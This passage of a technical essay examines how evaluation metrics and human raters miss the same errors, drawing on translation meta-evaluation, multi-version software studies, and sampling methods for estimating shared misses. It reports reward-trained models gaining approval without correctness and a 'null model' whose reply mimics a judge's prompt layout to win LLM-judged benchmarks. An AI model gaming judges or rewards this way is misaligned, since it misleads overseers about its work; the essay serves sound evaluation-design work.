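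This is partly because the total is roughly the sum of the adequacy and fluency penalties, so the one that varies more between systems has more influence on the ranking. On average, the systems' adequacy scores had a variance of 0.36 and their fluency scores had a variance of 0.12. A metric that detects adequacy errors will therefore do well in meta-evaluation even if it often misses fluency errors.

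The researchers made the comparison more balanced by rearranging existing translations into imaginary systems. One system received the most adequate translation of every sentence, the next the second most adequate, and so on. They did the same for fluency. Two of the 13 metrics then changed places. The table shows the share of system pairs that each metric put in the same order as MQM.

| Metric | Standard comparison | Balanced comparison |
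|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 XXL | 88.9% (1st) | 80.5% (7th) |
| The researchers' version of MetricX | 86.2% (7th) | 83.3% (3rd) |

Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, found two faults in this approach, which Shayegh had helped to develop. The imaginary systems were unrealistic. And an uneven balance is a problem only if it differs from that of translation systems in general, which nobody knows. They instead gave the real systems different weights and measured the balance as

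$$\beta = \frac{\text{variance of adequacy}}{\text{variance of adequacy} + \text{variance of fluency}}$$

Varying β repeatedly changed the order of the leading metrics on the 2023 Chinese-to-English data, but the ranking stayed largely the same on the 2024 English-to-German data. Removing systems at random could also change the rankings, and the adequacy–fluency balance was not the main cause of this instability. The balance is therefore one of several incidental features of the data that can determine which metric ranks first.

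Both studies argue that this balance shapes how metrics develop and, through them, the translation systems that researchers build. The changes in rank support the claim about metrics, but the claim about systems is an inference, because neither study developed translation systems under two different balances. Favoring adequacy may be right, since a mistranslation often does more harm than an awkward phrase. It leads to shared mistakes only where both the metric and the human total underweight a fault that readers care about.

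### Counting the errors that coincide

When an evaluation ends in a decision to accept or reject, shared errors can be counted. Suppose a team has 1,000 outputs it knows to be bad, and the metric and the raters each accept 200 of them. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to accept the same 40 outputs (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2), but the team finds 120 that both accepted.

| Bad outputs | Raters accept | Raters reject |
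|---|---|---|
| **Metric accepts** | 120 | 80 |
| **Metric rejects** | 80 | 720 |

The correlation between the errors is the excess in shared acceptances divided by its largest possible value, which is simple here because both acceptance rates are 0.2:

$$r = \frac{0.12 - 0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.5$$

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to check whether AI-written programs fail on the same tests. If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of T tests independently, they should share $F_iF_j/T$ failures on average. With the counts above, the paper's test gives a z-score of about 15.8, far too high to be chance.

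The extra shared misses make reviewing disagreements less useful. With 40 shared misses, the metric and the raters would disagree on 320 bad outputs, and an expert who reviewed those would find 89% of the 360 bad outputs that at least one signal had accepted. With 120 shared misses, the expert would find only 160 of 280, or 57%.

Shared misses also weaken agreement as evidence. Suppose we add 1,000 good outputs, and the metric and the raters each accept 80% of them independently. An output that the metric accepts then has an 80% chance of being good before anyone rates it. If the raters accept it too, the chance rises to 94% with 40 shared misses but only to 84% with 120. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a bias affects every repeated check of a label, a method that treats the checks as independent can even become almost certain of a wrong label.

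### Separately written programs that fail together

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and using the output that most versions produced. Some also proposed testing two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever they agreed. Developers make the same assumption about metrics and raters.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work is not enough. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If one picks two of their programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

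$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. So programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others.

The same reasoning could explain the 120 shared misses. Suppose a third of the 1,000 bad outputs look good enough that the metric and the raters each accept them 60% of the time, independently, and neither ever accepts the rest. Each signal then accepts 200, and both accept 1,000/3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 120. An error correlation of 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that both reward a particular shortcut. The outputs they sometimes accept might all have long padding, or they might just contain subtle errors of many kinds.

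Eckhardt and Lee also found that on any input where more than half of programmers would fail, adding versions to the majority vote makes failure more likely. The same applies to raters who judge separately. If 60% of raters would accept a certain bad output, a majority vote of three will accept it 65% of the time, and a majority vote of five 68%.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results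 with those of a thoroughly tested version.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the others each succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the number that their individual failure rates predict. On two of those tests, eight programs failed. The common faults that the researchers had analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so shared schooling does not explain the joint failures.

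About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Comparing the two programs would have revealed none of those 37 failures if their wrong answers matched.

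*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment in 2026 with 48 programs written by AI agents. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. They traced many of these to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had not blamed the specification for the shared faults they examined. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, but if failures had been independent, that average would have been less than one.

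Using more varied programs reduces the overlap in their failures but doesn't eliminate it. Nogueira and colleagues tested programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems and found that groups of three or five achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups from a single model achieved less than 30%.

A metric and a rater should differ more than two programs do, so Eckhardt and Lee's model may exaggerate their overlap. It assumes that both versions come from the same population of programmers. If the metric accepts bad output x with probability a(x) and the raters accept it with probability b(x), and the two decide separately, the chance that both accept a random bad output is

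$$E[ab] = E[a]\,E[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

The covariance can be negative, and then the signals share fewer misses than they would if they were independent. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) showed that this can happen with programs developed by different methods. Raters who reject fragments and a metric that detects wrong facts might complement each other in this way. But training or selecting the metric to agree with the raters makes a(x) more like b(x), which reduces that advantage.

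The analogy with programs understates the danger in another respect. Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two failing programs could give different wrong answers, and comparing them could reveal the problem. When a metric and a rater can only accept or reject an output, they always agree if both misjudge a bad one, so comparing them can't reveal the mistake.

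### Optimization keeps the bad outputs that both accept

Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for the high share of common faults. Programmers may make many of the same mistakes, or common mistakes may be more likely to survive debugging and testing. The second explanation applies directly to text and code. In the earlier example, a team that discards every output rejected by the metric or the raters removes 880 of the 1,000 bad outputs, but the metric and the raters both missed all 120 that remain.

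*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

Selection for a high score also favors the shortcut. In the length model, suppose that all the variables follow a normal distribution and a developer picks outputs that score two standard deviations above average on the metric. The averages for these outputs, in standard deviations above the mean, are:

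| | Increase |
|---|---|
| Metric score | 2.00 |
| Human rating | 1.67 |
| Length | 1.63 |
| Quality | 0.82 |

The raters would confirm most of the apparent improvement, although quality had risen by only half as much as the ratings. Training can produce worse results, because it changes what a model writes instead of just selecting from a fixed set. If a model can learn to add words more easily than to write better, length may account for nearly all of the gain.

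Wen and colleagues' experiments come closest to showing this, since training raised people's approval of the outputs without making them correct more often. The GPT-4o update had a related weakness, because its user trial measured the same thumbs-up ratings that had served as a training reward.

Optimization doesn't always have this effect. When the reward was based on the answer key or the full test suite, correctness improved and the false positive rates rose much less. Optimization does more harm when the model can get more of the reward without doing the task well.

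The comparison with the old software experiments is also weakest here. Knight and Leveson drew their test inputs at random and didn't search for ones on which the programs would fail together. Training against a reward, however, searches for outputs that score well, and if raters share the reward's weaknesses, it will find outputs that fool them too. The error rate after training may therefore be much higher than the one a team measured before it.

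## Tests that provoke a shared failure

An evaluation designer can try to provoke a shared failure instead of waiting for one to appear. The steps below are listed roughly in order of cost.

1. Remove evidence, such as the source text, and see whether the scores change.
2. Predict both scores from surface features, such as length.
3. Edit outputs so that their form and their correctness vary separately.
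4. Submit a system that does nothing but the shortcut.
5. Optimize against both signals while tracking an independent check.

Steps 1 and 2 can only raise a suspicion, because they don't show that any output is bad. Steps 3 to 5 can produce actual shared misses, because the designer knows or checks which outputs are wrong.

### Step 1: Remove the evidence

A metric without the source text cannot measure whether a translation is accurate. If it still agrees with human ratings about as well as ordinary metrics do, that level of agreement is poor evidence that the ordinary metrics measure accuracy.

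In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) built three such metrics, which they called sentinel metrics. They trained a language model on human ratings from the WMT competitions of 2017 to 2022, much as developers train ordinary learned metrics, but gave each version only one text, either the translation (the "candidate"), the source or the reference. The source-only and reference-only versions therefore scored translations that were not in their input.

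The researchers then added the sentinels to the Chinese-to-English metrics from the 2023 competition. Metrics that did not differ significantly share a rank, so the lowest rank in the right-hand column is 14th.

| Metric | Rank across all translations | Rank among translations of the same sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate-only sentinel | 3rd | 11th |
| Source-only sentinel | 4th | 14th |
| Reference-only sentinel | 5th | 14th |
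| GEMBA-MQM, a judge based on GPT-4 | 7th | 1st |
| COMET | 9th | 4th |

The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can't distinguish good translations of that sentence from bad ones. It can still predict ratings across different sentences, because translations of harder sentences contain more errors. Comparing only translations of the same sentence removes that advantage.

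The strongest learned metrics may use the same patterns. Scores from the four that beat all the sentinels correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 with the source-only sentinel's scores, but at only 0.63 to 0.65 with the human ratings. Some of the correlation with the sentinel must come from similar design and training data. But one of the four, an ensemble version of XCOMET, almost never gave more than 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although professionals rated many of these perfect or nearly so. Longer translations contain more errors on average, so a metric can predict ratings more accurately overall by marking them all down.

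The candidate-only sentinel is harder to interpret. Averaged over the six sentence-level comparisons of 2023, it ranked 10th of 33, just above COMET. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) ranked it among 26 metrics on English-to-German data from 2024, using four measures of agreement with the professionals.

| Measure of agreement | Candidate-only sentinel | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|
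| Correlation across all translations | 10th | 9th |
| Correlation within each sentence, averaged | 11th | 4th |
| Share of pairs in the right order, with ties | 6th | 11th |
| Correlation of score differences within sentences | 16th | 7th |

The sentinel did best under the pair-order measure, which counts every pair of translations equally, however small the difference between them. DiIanni and Deutsch suggest that the sentinel detects many small fluency errors, which professionals mark often but penalize lightly. To test this, they built a perfect detector for each type of error. Detectors of frequent errors ranked higher under the pair-order measure, while detectors of heavily penalized errors ranked higher under the measure based on score differences. DiIanni and Deutsch designed the second measure themselves and treated the sentinel's rank of 16th as a point in that measure's favor,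 so the low rank is not independent evidence that the sentinel is weak.

A high rank for a candidate-only metric doesn't prove that it uses a shortcut, because fluency is part of quality and accurate systems tend to be fluent too. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, the professionals' fluency scores alone put 76% of system pairs in the same order as their total scores. The source-only and reference-only sentinels give better evidence of a shortcut, because their scores can't reflect the quality of the translation.

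The designer should also randomly assign some raters to work without the source. Their scores may barely differ from those of raters who have it, as in the 2022 summary study. The comparison is more informative if some outputs contain errors that only the source reveals. If raters with the source accept those outputs as often as raters without it, they are not using it to catch the errors.

### Step 2: Predict both scores from surface features

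Removing the source doesn't show what the scores depend on instead, so the designer can also measure simple features of each output and check how well they predict the metric's scores and the human ratings.

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, did this for summaries and dialogue. For summaries, they used human ratings of whether the output of 16 systems was faithful to the article. Their main surface feature was density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. They compared it with DAE and FactCC, two learned metrics for detecting unfaithful summaries. Density correlated with the ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC did.

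For dialogue, the researchers used reply length and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model. Neither takes the conversation into account. On TopicalChat, one of three datasets, the two together predicted ratings significantly better than any learned metric. On the other two datasets, the best surface measure did about as well as the best learned metric.

The learned metrics also correlated more with these features than with the ratings they were supposed to predict.

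| Metric | Data | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with a surface feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | News summaries | 0.36 | 0.59 (density) |
| DAE | News summaries | 0.38 | 0.76 (density) |
| USL-H | PersonaChat dialogue | 0.50 | 0.51 (length) |
| USL-H | TopicalChat dialogue | 0.32 | 0.36 (length) |

Copying is a reasonable sign of faithfulness, but it doesn't help compare systems that all copy about equally little. Durmus and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only systems that copied little and had faithfulness ratings above 4.5 out of 5. The table shows the share of system pairs that each measure ranked in the same order as the raters did.

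| Measure | All systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Guessing would get about 50%, so the existing metrics were useless for choosing among the best systems. These systems' human ratings were all above 4.5, and therefore close together, so the human ranking may be partly noise. The researchers trained the new metric to judge faithfulness while penalizing it for encoding any information from which a second component could predict density. A version of FactCC built on the same kind of base model, but without this penalty, got only 28%.

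To apply this to a shared failure, the designer has to check how much of the agreement between the metric and the raters remains after accounting for the feature. If M is the metric's score, R the rating and S the feature, the partial correlation is

$$r_{MR\cdot S} = \frac{r_{MR} - r_{MS}\,r_{RS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MS}^2)(1-r_{RS}^2)}}$$

Suppose the metric and the ratings correlate at 0.60, and each correlates with length at 0.70. The partial correlation controlling for length is (0.60 − 0.49)/0.51, or 0.22, so length could account for most of the agreement.

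Another easy test is to add a small length bonus to the metric and repeat the meta-evaluation. If agreement with the raters rises, their ratings favor length more than the metric does. Shayegh and Kazemi tested meta-evaluation methods in a similar way, adding controlled signals to real metrics so that they knew how the altered versions should differ.

None of these calculations can show that a feature is a shortcut rather than a sign of real quality. Durmus and colleagues call a feature spurious if it correlates with human judgment in ordinary data but not in carefully constructed test data, where the metric's scores still correlate with the feature. The designer therefore has to construct such data.

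### Step 3: Vary form and correctness separately

The designer needs four versions of each output to separate form from correctness: correct and plain, correct and polished, incorrect and plain, and incorrect and polished. The incorrect versions can contain one planted error. The polished versions can have headings or more confident wording but no new facts. Each rater should see only one version of a given output, because a comparison would reveal the edit.

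Suppose this hypothetical experiment gives the following acceptance rates.

| Content | Judged by | Plain | Polished | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Metric | 30% | 60% | +30 |
| Wrong | Raters | 25% | 65% | +40 |
| Right | Metric | 75% | 90% | +15 |
| Right | Raters | 80% | 95% | +15 |

Polishing the outputs doubles the metric's false positive rate and more than doubles the raters'. It also makes both worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. The gap between how often the metric accepts correct outputs and how often it accepts incorrect ones falls from 45 percentage points for plain outputs to 30 for polished ones. For the raters, the gap falls from 55 points to 30.

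Polish leads both the metric and the raters to accept more wrong outputs, but it may do so by making every output more appealing rather than by specifically hiding errors. Its effect on acceptance rates is larger for wrong outputs, but right outputs start close to 100%, so they have less room to rise. In terms of odds (acceptances divided by rejections), the effects are similar. Polish multiplies the metric's odds by 3.5 for wrong outputs and 3 for right ones, and the raters' odds by about 5.6 and 4.8.

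These rates also limit how many wrong outputs the metric and the raters can both accept. Both accept at most 25% of the plain ones, because the raters accept no more than that. Both must accept at least 25% of the polished ones, because 60% and 65% add up to 125%, which is 25 points over 100%. Polish therefore can't have reduced the share of wrong outputs that both accept. If the metric and the raters decided independently, that share would rise from 7.5% to 39%. The designer has to record both verdicts on every output to find the actual share.

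#### Planting errors

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested automatic metrics on many kinds of planted error. They damaged human-written texts and scored both the original and damaged versions. A metric failed if the damaged texts did not score lower, or if more damage did not lower the score further.

Metrics passed most of the tests but had some striking failures. Cutting off the end of a news summary did not reliably lower its BERTScore F1. Recall fell, but precision rose, probably because different summaries of an article resemble each other more at the beginning than at the end. MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones, depended heavily on where an error was. Ten random tokens at the start of each text lowered its score by 1.3%, while ten at the end lowered it by 99.4%. MAUVE's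 default version represented each text by GPT-2's internal state at the last token, which mostly reflects nearby words.

Whether a metric passes a test can also depend on the data. Every metric passed the truncation test on standard WMT translations, where the two human versions differed by only a few words and missing text was easy to detect. BLEU passed all the translation tests, although newer metrics agree better with human ratings. He and colleagues warn that passing every test doesn't prove that a metric has no blind spots, and that artificial errors don't cover real ones well.

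These studies did not test human raters, so to find shared failures, a designer would have to show raters the same damaged texts. The designer should also check that each edit changed only what was intended, which was doubtful for the swapped names in translation references.

#### Searching for biases automatically

A language model can suggest edits that the designer hasn't considered. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts from seven known biases of LLM judges and searches for more.

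- A "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers to exploit a known bias, such as a preference for long answers.
- The judge under test compares each rewritten answer with a right one and explains its choice. When it chooses wrongly, the program asks it to explain its reasoning further.
- The teacher reads these explanations, names any new biases and merges duplicates.
- For each new bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench. The program keeps the bias if the judge's error rate goes up.

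The program repeats this up to four times. It found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges, and the rewritten answers raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. The biases included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that exactly matched the wording of the source.

The number of biases is probably too high, because the program keeps a bias after any increase in errors, however small, and some of these increases may be noise. Length also explains more than Lai and colleagues suggest. In a check on RewardBench, another dataset, the rewritten answers raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4% and a Mistral judge's from 34.7% to 54.7%. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length, the rates were 27.9% and 36.1%. They conclude that length is not the main cause because errors were still above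 the original level, but about nine tenths of the increase had disappeared. Cutting the answers may also have removed other persuasive material, so length may not account for all of that reduction.

The rewriting rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. The share of pairs in which the two answers were the same rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%.

Lai and colleagues also used ten biases from their smallest judge to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, and the best of five judges, Doubao-Seed-1.6, did so 20.4% of the time. Weaknesses found in a small judge can therefore affect much stronger ones. The error rates are high partly because the researchers kept only examples that had fooled another model, Qwen3-32B, in both answer orders.

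BiasScope tests only LLM judges. To test for a shared failure, the designer can treat its list of biases as hypotheses, turn them into crossed edits, and show the edits to people.

### Step 4: Submit a system that does nothing but the shortcut

A null system doesn't attempt the task. If it scores well, the score can't be good evidence that other systems perform the task.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", which give the same reply to every instruction, using an older version of GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. The best null model had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on this benchmark, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. The null model also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

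The researchers first tried replies that contained self-praise or requests to win, and the examples they print won less than 1% of the time. The successful reply imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so that the judge misread which texts it was comparing. The null model's win rate was 76.9% before the length correction, which is meant to stop long replies from winning unfairly. The correction raised that rate because the null model's reply was short.

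Only the automatic signal failed here. The researchers ran no human evaluation but assumed that people would never choose a reply that ignored the instruction, an assumption few would dispute.

People could spot several of the null outputs in He and colleagues' tests just as easily. A text that consisted only of a claim to be a coherent and relevant summary scored 0.905 on UniEval, a learned metric, while real human summaries scored 0.864. On ROUGE-L, the fake summary scored less than half as much as the real ones, so checking a second automatic metric would have exposed it. Random strings of common four-word phrases also scored better on perplexity than Wikipedia paragraphs.

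A test can provoke a shared failure only if its null system produces something that a rater might accept. The system could give raters who have no source a fluent translation of a different sentence, or give people who can't look up the answer a confident one with invented reasons. A null program could store the right outputs for a few obvious inputs and return them without calculating anything. The designer should mix these outputs with ordinary ones so that raters don't become suspicious.

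If the metric and the human raters both accept outputs built to exploit a particular shortcut, the test designer has found errors that both miss and knows which shortcut produced them. Rejection is less informative, because a translation that ignores its source entirely may be easy to catch, while a mostly accurate one whose fluent wording hides an error may still pass. Testing a null system, which ignores its input, also doesn't show how often real systems use the shortcut.

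### Step 5: Optimize against both signals

The last step is to search for outputs that score well both on the metric and with raters. For each task, the designer generates sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates and keeps those in each set that the metric scores highest. Raters choose winners from these, and new raters judge the winners. An independent check, such as an answer key, measures how many winners are correct but is not used to choose them. If metric scores and rater approval rise with the number of candidates while correctness stays flat, the search has found a shared shortcut, as Wen and colleagues' programming experiment did.

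A metric or group of raters used to select outputs cannot also measure the resulting improvement, because selection favors outputs that they overrate. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference when the same or related metrics are used to both improve and evaluate a system.

The translation model Tower-v2 7B generated 20 candidates for each sentence, and a metric selected one. The table shows the average scores for English to Chinese, where higher is better.

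| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 43.23 |
| By COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 39.75 |
| By BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 38.91 |

COMET and BLEURT each gave the highest score to the translations selected using that metric, and each scored the translations selected using the other metric below the original translations. A developer would report an improvement of more than a point using only COMET but a clear decline using chrF, although chrF may be penalizing good paraphrases.

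Switching to another learned metric may not solve the problem. In the other three language directions, COMET and BLEURT each scored the other's selections as improvements. The two metrics have similar designs and training data, so their agreement may partly reflect shared errors.

One entry in the 2024 WMT competition, a version of Tower-v2, used COMET to select its translations. The organizers' preliminary ranking, which used two other learned metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi, put this entry first in all 11 language pairs, but the human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

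Pombal and colleagues then measured how well metrics ranked this entry against the others, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement with the human ranking. COMET, the metric that had interfered, scored 0.828, no worse than the usual replacements, MetricX (0.822) and XCOMET (0.820).

Their own correction, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET's scores from several other metrics, using translations that no metric had selected. It then replaces the inflated COMET scores with its predictions. It also got 0.828 overall, but among strong systems it scored only slightly higher than COMET, 0.685 against 0.678. Other choices of training data and metrics raised the overall figure to as much as 0.866. MintAdjust's predictions still depend on metrics that may share COMET's errors, so they can't replace an independent check.

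LLM judges have the same problem. When the judge Prometheus 2 selected Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their average COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Optimizing with a metric can still improve a system when interference occurs. When Pombal and colleagues used metrics to select training data instead of final translations, most metrics scored the resulting systems higher than one trained on random data. But the metrics also favored systems trained on data selected with those same metrics, so the researchers could not tell which metric had selected the best data.

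Optimization can reveal only the shortcuts that the generating model is able to produce. A stronger model, or a longer search, may find others.

### Shortcuts that nobody has imagined

Tests that use surface features, crossed edits or null systems all start with a designer's guess about what might fool the metrics and raters. A designer who doesn't think of exact matches with the source's wording, for example, won't measure or vary them.

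Neither removing evidence nor optimization requires such a guess. Perrella and colleagues did not specify which features the source-only sentinel should use, and its high rank exposed a fault in the meta-evaluation before anyone had identified all the patterns behind it. Wen and colleagues' model learned to write tangled programs, although its reward did not depend on readability.

Automated search helps with the steps that do need a guess, but its results depend on the dataset and the teacher model. BiasScope found few new biases in its later rounds because it had run out of what its teacher could find in that dataset, which doesn't mean the list was nearly complete. When Lai and colleagues ran a single round on a larger dataset, they found 12 biases in a Mistral judge with a quarter of the data and 27 with all of it. For a Llama judge, a stronger teacher found 19 biases and a weaker one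 found 9. The search can find only biases that the teacher is able to describe.

The objection is partly right. These steps can prove that a shared failure exists, but passing them all doesn't rule one out. To find failures that no test anticipated, the designer also has to check a random sample of the outputs that both signals accepted.

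## Estimating how much both signals miss

In the opening example, a metric and a group of raters both accepted 700 of a team's 1,000 outputs, and the team could not tell whether 150 of the 700 were bad or none were. It can find out by giving a random sample of the 700 an independent check. If 150 were bad, ten random checks would have a 91% chance of finding at least one.

Showing that bad outputs are rare takes more work. If a share p of the jointly accepted outputs is bad, the chance that n random checks find none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p:

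$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Random checks, none bad | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the checks find bad outputs, the estimate is their share of the outputs checked. Six bad outputs in 300 gives 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

This arithmetic assumes that the independent check is always right. If it catches only 80% of bad outputs, the bound after 300 clean checks rises to about 1.2%. If it also rejects some good outputs, a standard correction by Rogan and Gladen (1978) applies:

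$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{share rejected} - f}{s - f}$$

Here s is the share of bad outputs that the check catches, and f is the share of good outputs that it wrongly rejects. If a check with s = 80% and f = 2% rejects 5% of the sample, the estimated true rate of bad outputs is 3.8%. Planted errors can be used to estimate s roughly, though real errors may be harder to catch.

The checkers shouldn't know that both signals accepted an output, since this could make them lenient. The team can hide it by mixing some rejected outputs into the sample. The team also needs a new sample each time it retrains the system.

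### Checking more of the risky outputs

A team may want to check more of the outputs that look risky, such as very long or very confident ones. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs that both signals accepted look risky. The team checks 200 of these and finds 20 bad, then checks 100 of the other 9,000 and finds one. Pooling the results gives an error rate of 21 in 300, or 7%, which is far too high because risky outputs make up two thirds of the sample but only a tenth of the accepted outputs.

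To remove the bias, the team weights each checked output by the number of outputs it represents. Each risky one represents 1,000/200 = 5, and each of the others represents 9,000/100 = 90. The estimate is 20 × 5 + 1 × 90 = 190 bad outputs, or 1.9%. In general, if output i was selected with probability $\pi_i$ and $y_i$ is 1 when it is bad, the estimated number of bad outputs is the sum of $y_i/\pi_i$ over the sample. This works only if every output had some chance of selection, so a team that checks only risky outputs learns nothing about failures among the outputs it didn't expect to fail.

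Finding more bad outputs does not always make the estimate more precise. The table compares three ways to use 300 checks, assuming that 10% of risky outputs and 1% of the rest are bad.

| Risky outputs checked | Others checked | Bad outputs found, on average | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 (simple random sample) | About 270 | 6 | 0.8 points |
| 75 | 225 | 10 | 0.7 points |
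| 200 | 100 | 21 | 0.9 points |

The method in the last row is best for collecting examples to study, but it estimates the overall rate less precisely than a simple random sample. The few checks on ordinary outputs each carry a weight of 90, so one more or one fewer bad output among them changes the estimate by almost a percentage point.

### Why the overlap between the signals is not enough

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then seeing how many of a second catch are already marked. This capture-recapture method seems to offer a way to count shared misses without checking any jointly accepted outputs. If one signal flags $n_1$ bad outputs, the other flags $n_2$ and both flag m, the estimated total is

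$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 bad outputs, the two signals' errors correlate at 0.5. Each signal flags 800 and both flag 720, so together they flag 880 and miss 120. The formula estimates a total of 800 × 800/720, or about 889 bad outputs, which implies that both signals missed only about nine instead of 120.

The formula fails because it assumes that the metric and the raters catch bad outputs independently. The metric caught 720 of the 800 that the raters flagged, or 90%, and the formula applies that rate to all bad outputs. But the 800 were mostly easy to catch, and the metric caught only 80 of the other 200 bad outputs, or 40%.

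The team can't detect this from the overlap. It would see 720 outputs flagged by both signals and 80 flagged by each alone whether nine, 120 or 1,000 other faulty outputs had passed both. Any estimate of the number missed depends on an assumption about how strongly the two signals' errors are correlated, and testing that assumption requires checking outputs that both signals accepted.

Directly checking a random sample of the outputs that both signals accept gives a much better estimate. Suppose both signals accept 760 outputs, including the 120 shared misses. A random sample of 100 would contain about 16 bad outputs, which scales up to an estimate of around 120, with a margin of error of about 50.

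### Correcting a metric with a few ratings

Prediction-powered evaluation combines a large number of metric scores with a small number of human ratings. Suppose a metric's scores average 0.80 on 10,000 unrated outputs. On another 200 outputs, which people have rated, the metric's scores average 0.81 and the human ratings average 0.69. The metric overstates the ratings by 0.12 on those 200, so the corrected estimate for the system is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

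With L rated and U unrated outputs, the general formula is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} F(X_j) + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}}\bigl(Y_j - \lambda F(X_j)\bigr)$$

where F is the metric's score, Y is the human score, and λ sets how much the metric counts. The example used λ = 1. In practice one estimates the best λ from the rated outputs. If the metric has nothing to do with the ratings, λ should be near zero, which leaves the plain average of the ratings.

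*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* tested this by estimating the difference in human score between two systems on six sets of WMT translations from 2022 to 2024. The researchers treated the difference across all rated segments as the truth, and repeatedly drew 20 to 200 segments with ratings and 800 without. The 95% confidence intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, an LLM judge, were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on the human ratings alone.

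When there are many unrated outputs, the share of ratings a metric saves is roughly the square of the correlation between its score differences and the raters'. In the six datasets, this correlation averaged only 0.17 to 0.25 over all metrics and pairs of systems. A correlation of 0.25 would save about 6% of the ratings, so many metrics must save very little, although the better ones save more.

How a team collects the ratings can matter more than the metric. Rating different segments for each system, instead of the same segments for all of them, increased the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average. The researchers also found that the standard significance test could report too many false differences when ratings were few, and they propose a permutation test for these cases.

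Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had described an earlier form of the method. They collected 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions, but the correction reduced the cost of evaluation by only 7% to 13%. Their analysis explains why. The number of ratings needed falls by a factor of

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}$$

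where ρ is the metric's correlation with the average rating that an output would get from many raters, and γ is the variance between raters divided by the variance between outputs. For overall summary quality, γ was 1.00. Even a perfect metric would then only halve the number of ratings, because the metric can't remove the raters' own noise. Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric could do better in the worst case.

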